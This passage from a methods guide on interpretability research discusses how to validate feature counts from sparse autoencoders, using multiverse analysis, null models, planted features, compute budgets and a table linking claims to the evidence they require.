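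A multiverse analysis doesn't require an average, and it can leave out settings that nobody would defend. The researcher can exclude a setting for a reason unrelated to the count, such as the procedure missing most of the planted features there. If the third setting fails that test, the remaining two support the claim that A's count is 1.8 to 2 times B's, and the report should mention the exclusion. Excluding the third setting because it reverses the ranking would assume the conclusion.

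The other objection is that methods may agree only because they share a bias. Korznikov and colleagues give grounds for this worry, since their partly random autoencoders nearly matched trained ones on several standard tests. A dictionary could therefore score well on all of those tests even when much of it is random.

No finite set of methods can rule out a shared bias, but a researcher can look for one. If both methods might overlook rare features, the researcher can plant some and check whether the methods find them. Two methods with opposite biases are more informative together than two with similar biases. For example, noising and denoising tend to miss different components of a circuit, so neither method's bias alone would explain a component that both find. Where the two methods disagree, the gap between their counts shows roughly how much the count depends on the choice of method.

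### The cost of testing

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, for models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. At that rate, training 75 autoencoders to cover five dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and five seeds would take 900 hours. Running 20 null models at each of the 15 combinations of size and sparsity, with one seed each, would take another 3,600 hours. Larger models would take longer.

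Other tests take far less compute. Training an autoencoder on the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a faster processor, so training 75 takes at most 25 hours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null models need not take much compute either. Many methods require no training, and several kinds of null model need no more than one pass through the network.

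When a method uses a learned dictionary, each null model needs its own, because training the dictionary is part of the procedure. Reusing the real model's dictionary would save time but bias the test. The dictionary would fit the activations it was trained on better than any others, and the real model would stand out for that reason alone.

A researcher with a limited budget can start with planted features, because a procedure that fails there is not worth running at scale. The researcher can then run a handful of seeds and 20 null models at one setting chosen in advance, and test the full range of settings later if those results justify it. At the rate above, the null models take about 240 hours. Testing a smaller model also takes less compute, but the result applies to the larger one only if the procedure behaves similarly on both, which is a question of measurement invariance. Outside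 researchers often cannot run these tests on the most capable models because the companies do not release the weights.

### Choosing the words

Whatever the budget, the wording should match the tests that the researcher ran, and any test not run should be treated as not passed. In the first two-model case, the evidence supports a stable comparison between counts. It would support a comparison between the models themselves only if tests with planted features showed that the method was equally sensitive in both. In the second case, the researcher can report each count with its setting but should not rank the models.

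A lower bound needs separate evidence for each unit and a reason to think the units are distinct. For example, a researcher might show that 12 directions each have an effect on the model's behaviour that no combination of the other 11 can produce. The researcher could then report "at least 12" directions, which would remain true even if someone found more later.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Model sentence |
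|---|---|---|
| Property of the model | A definition of the unit that names no procedure; counts that agree across defensible settings and dissimilar methods, differ from suitable null models, track planted numbers and predict an outside result | "On these inputs, this layer represents 12 concepts of this kind, give or take two." |
| Stable comparison only | Counts that change with the settings while their ratio or order does not; equal sensitivity to planted features if the claim is about the models and not only their counts | "At every setting tested, the count for model A was about twice that for model B; neither count is stable by itself." |
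| Lower bound only | Separate confirmation of each unit and of its distinctness, with no limit on how many the method misses | "This layer has at least 12 directions with distinct effects on the output." |
| Property under a declared procedure | A repeatable count at stated settings that differs from suitable null models but changes under other defensible settings | "With dictionary D and threshold t, an average of 41 latents are active per sentence in this collection." |
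| No supported reading | A count that varies widely between seeds, that null models match, or that does not respond to planted features | "The procedure gave 41, but random networks gave 35 to 50, so the figure is not evidence of what the model has learned." |
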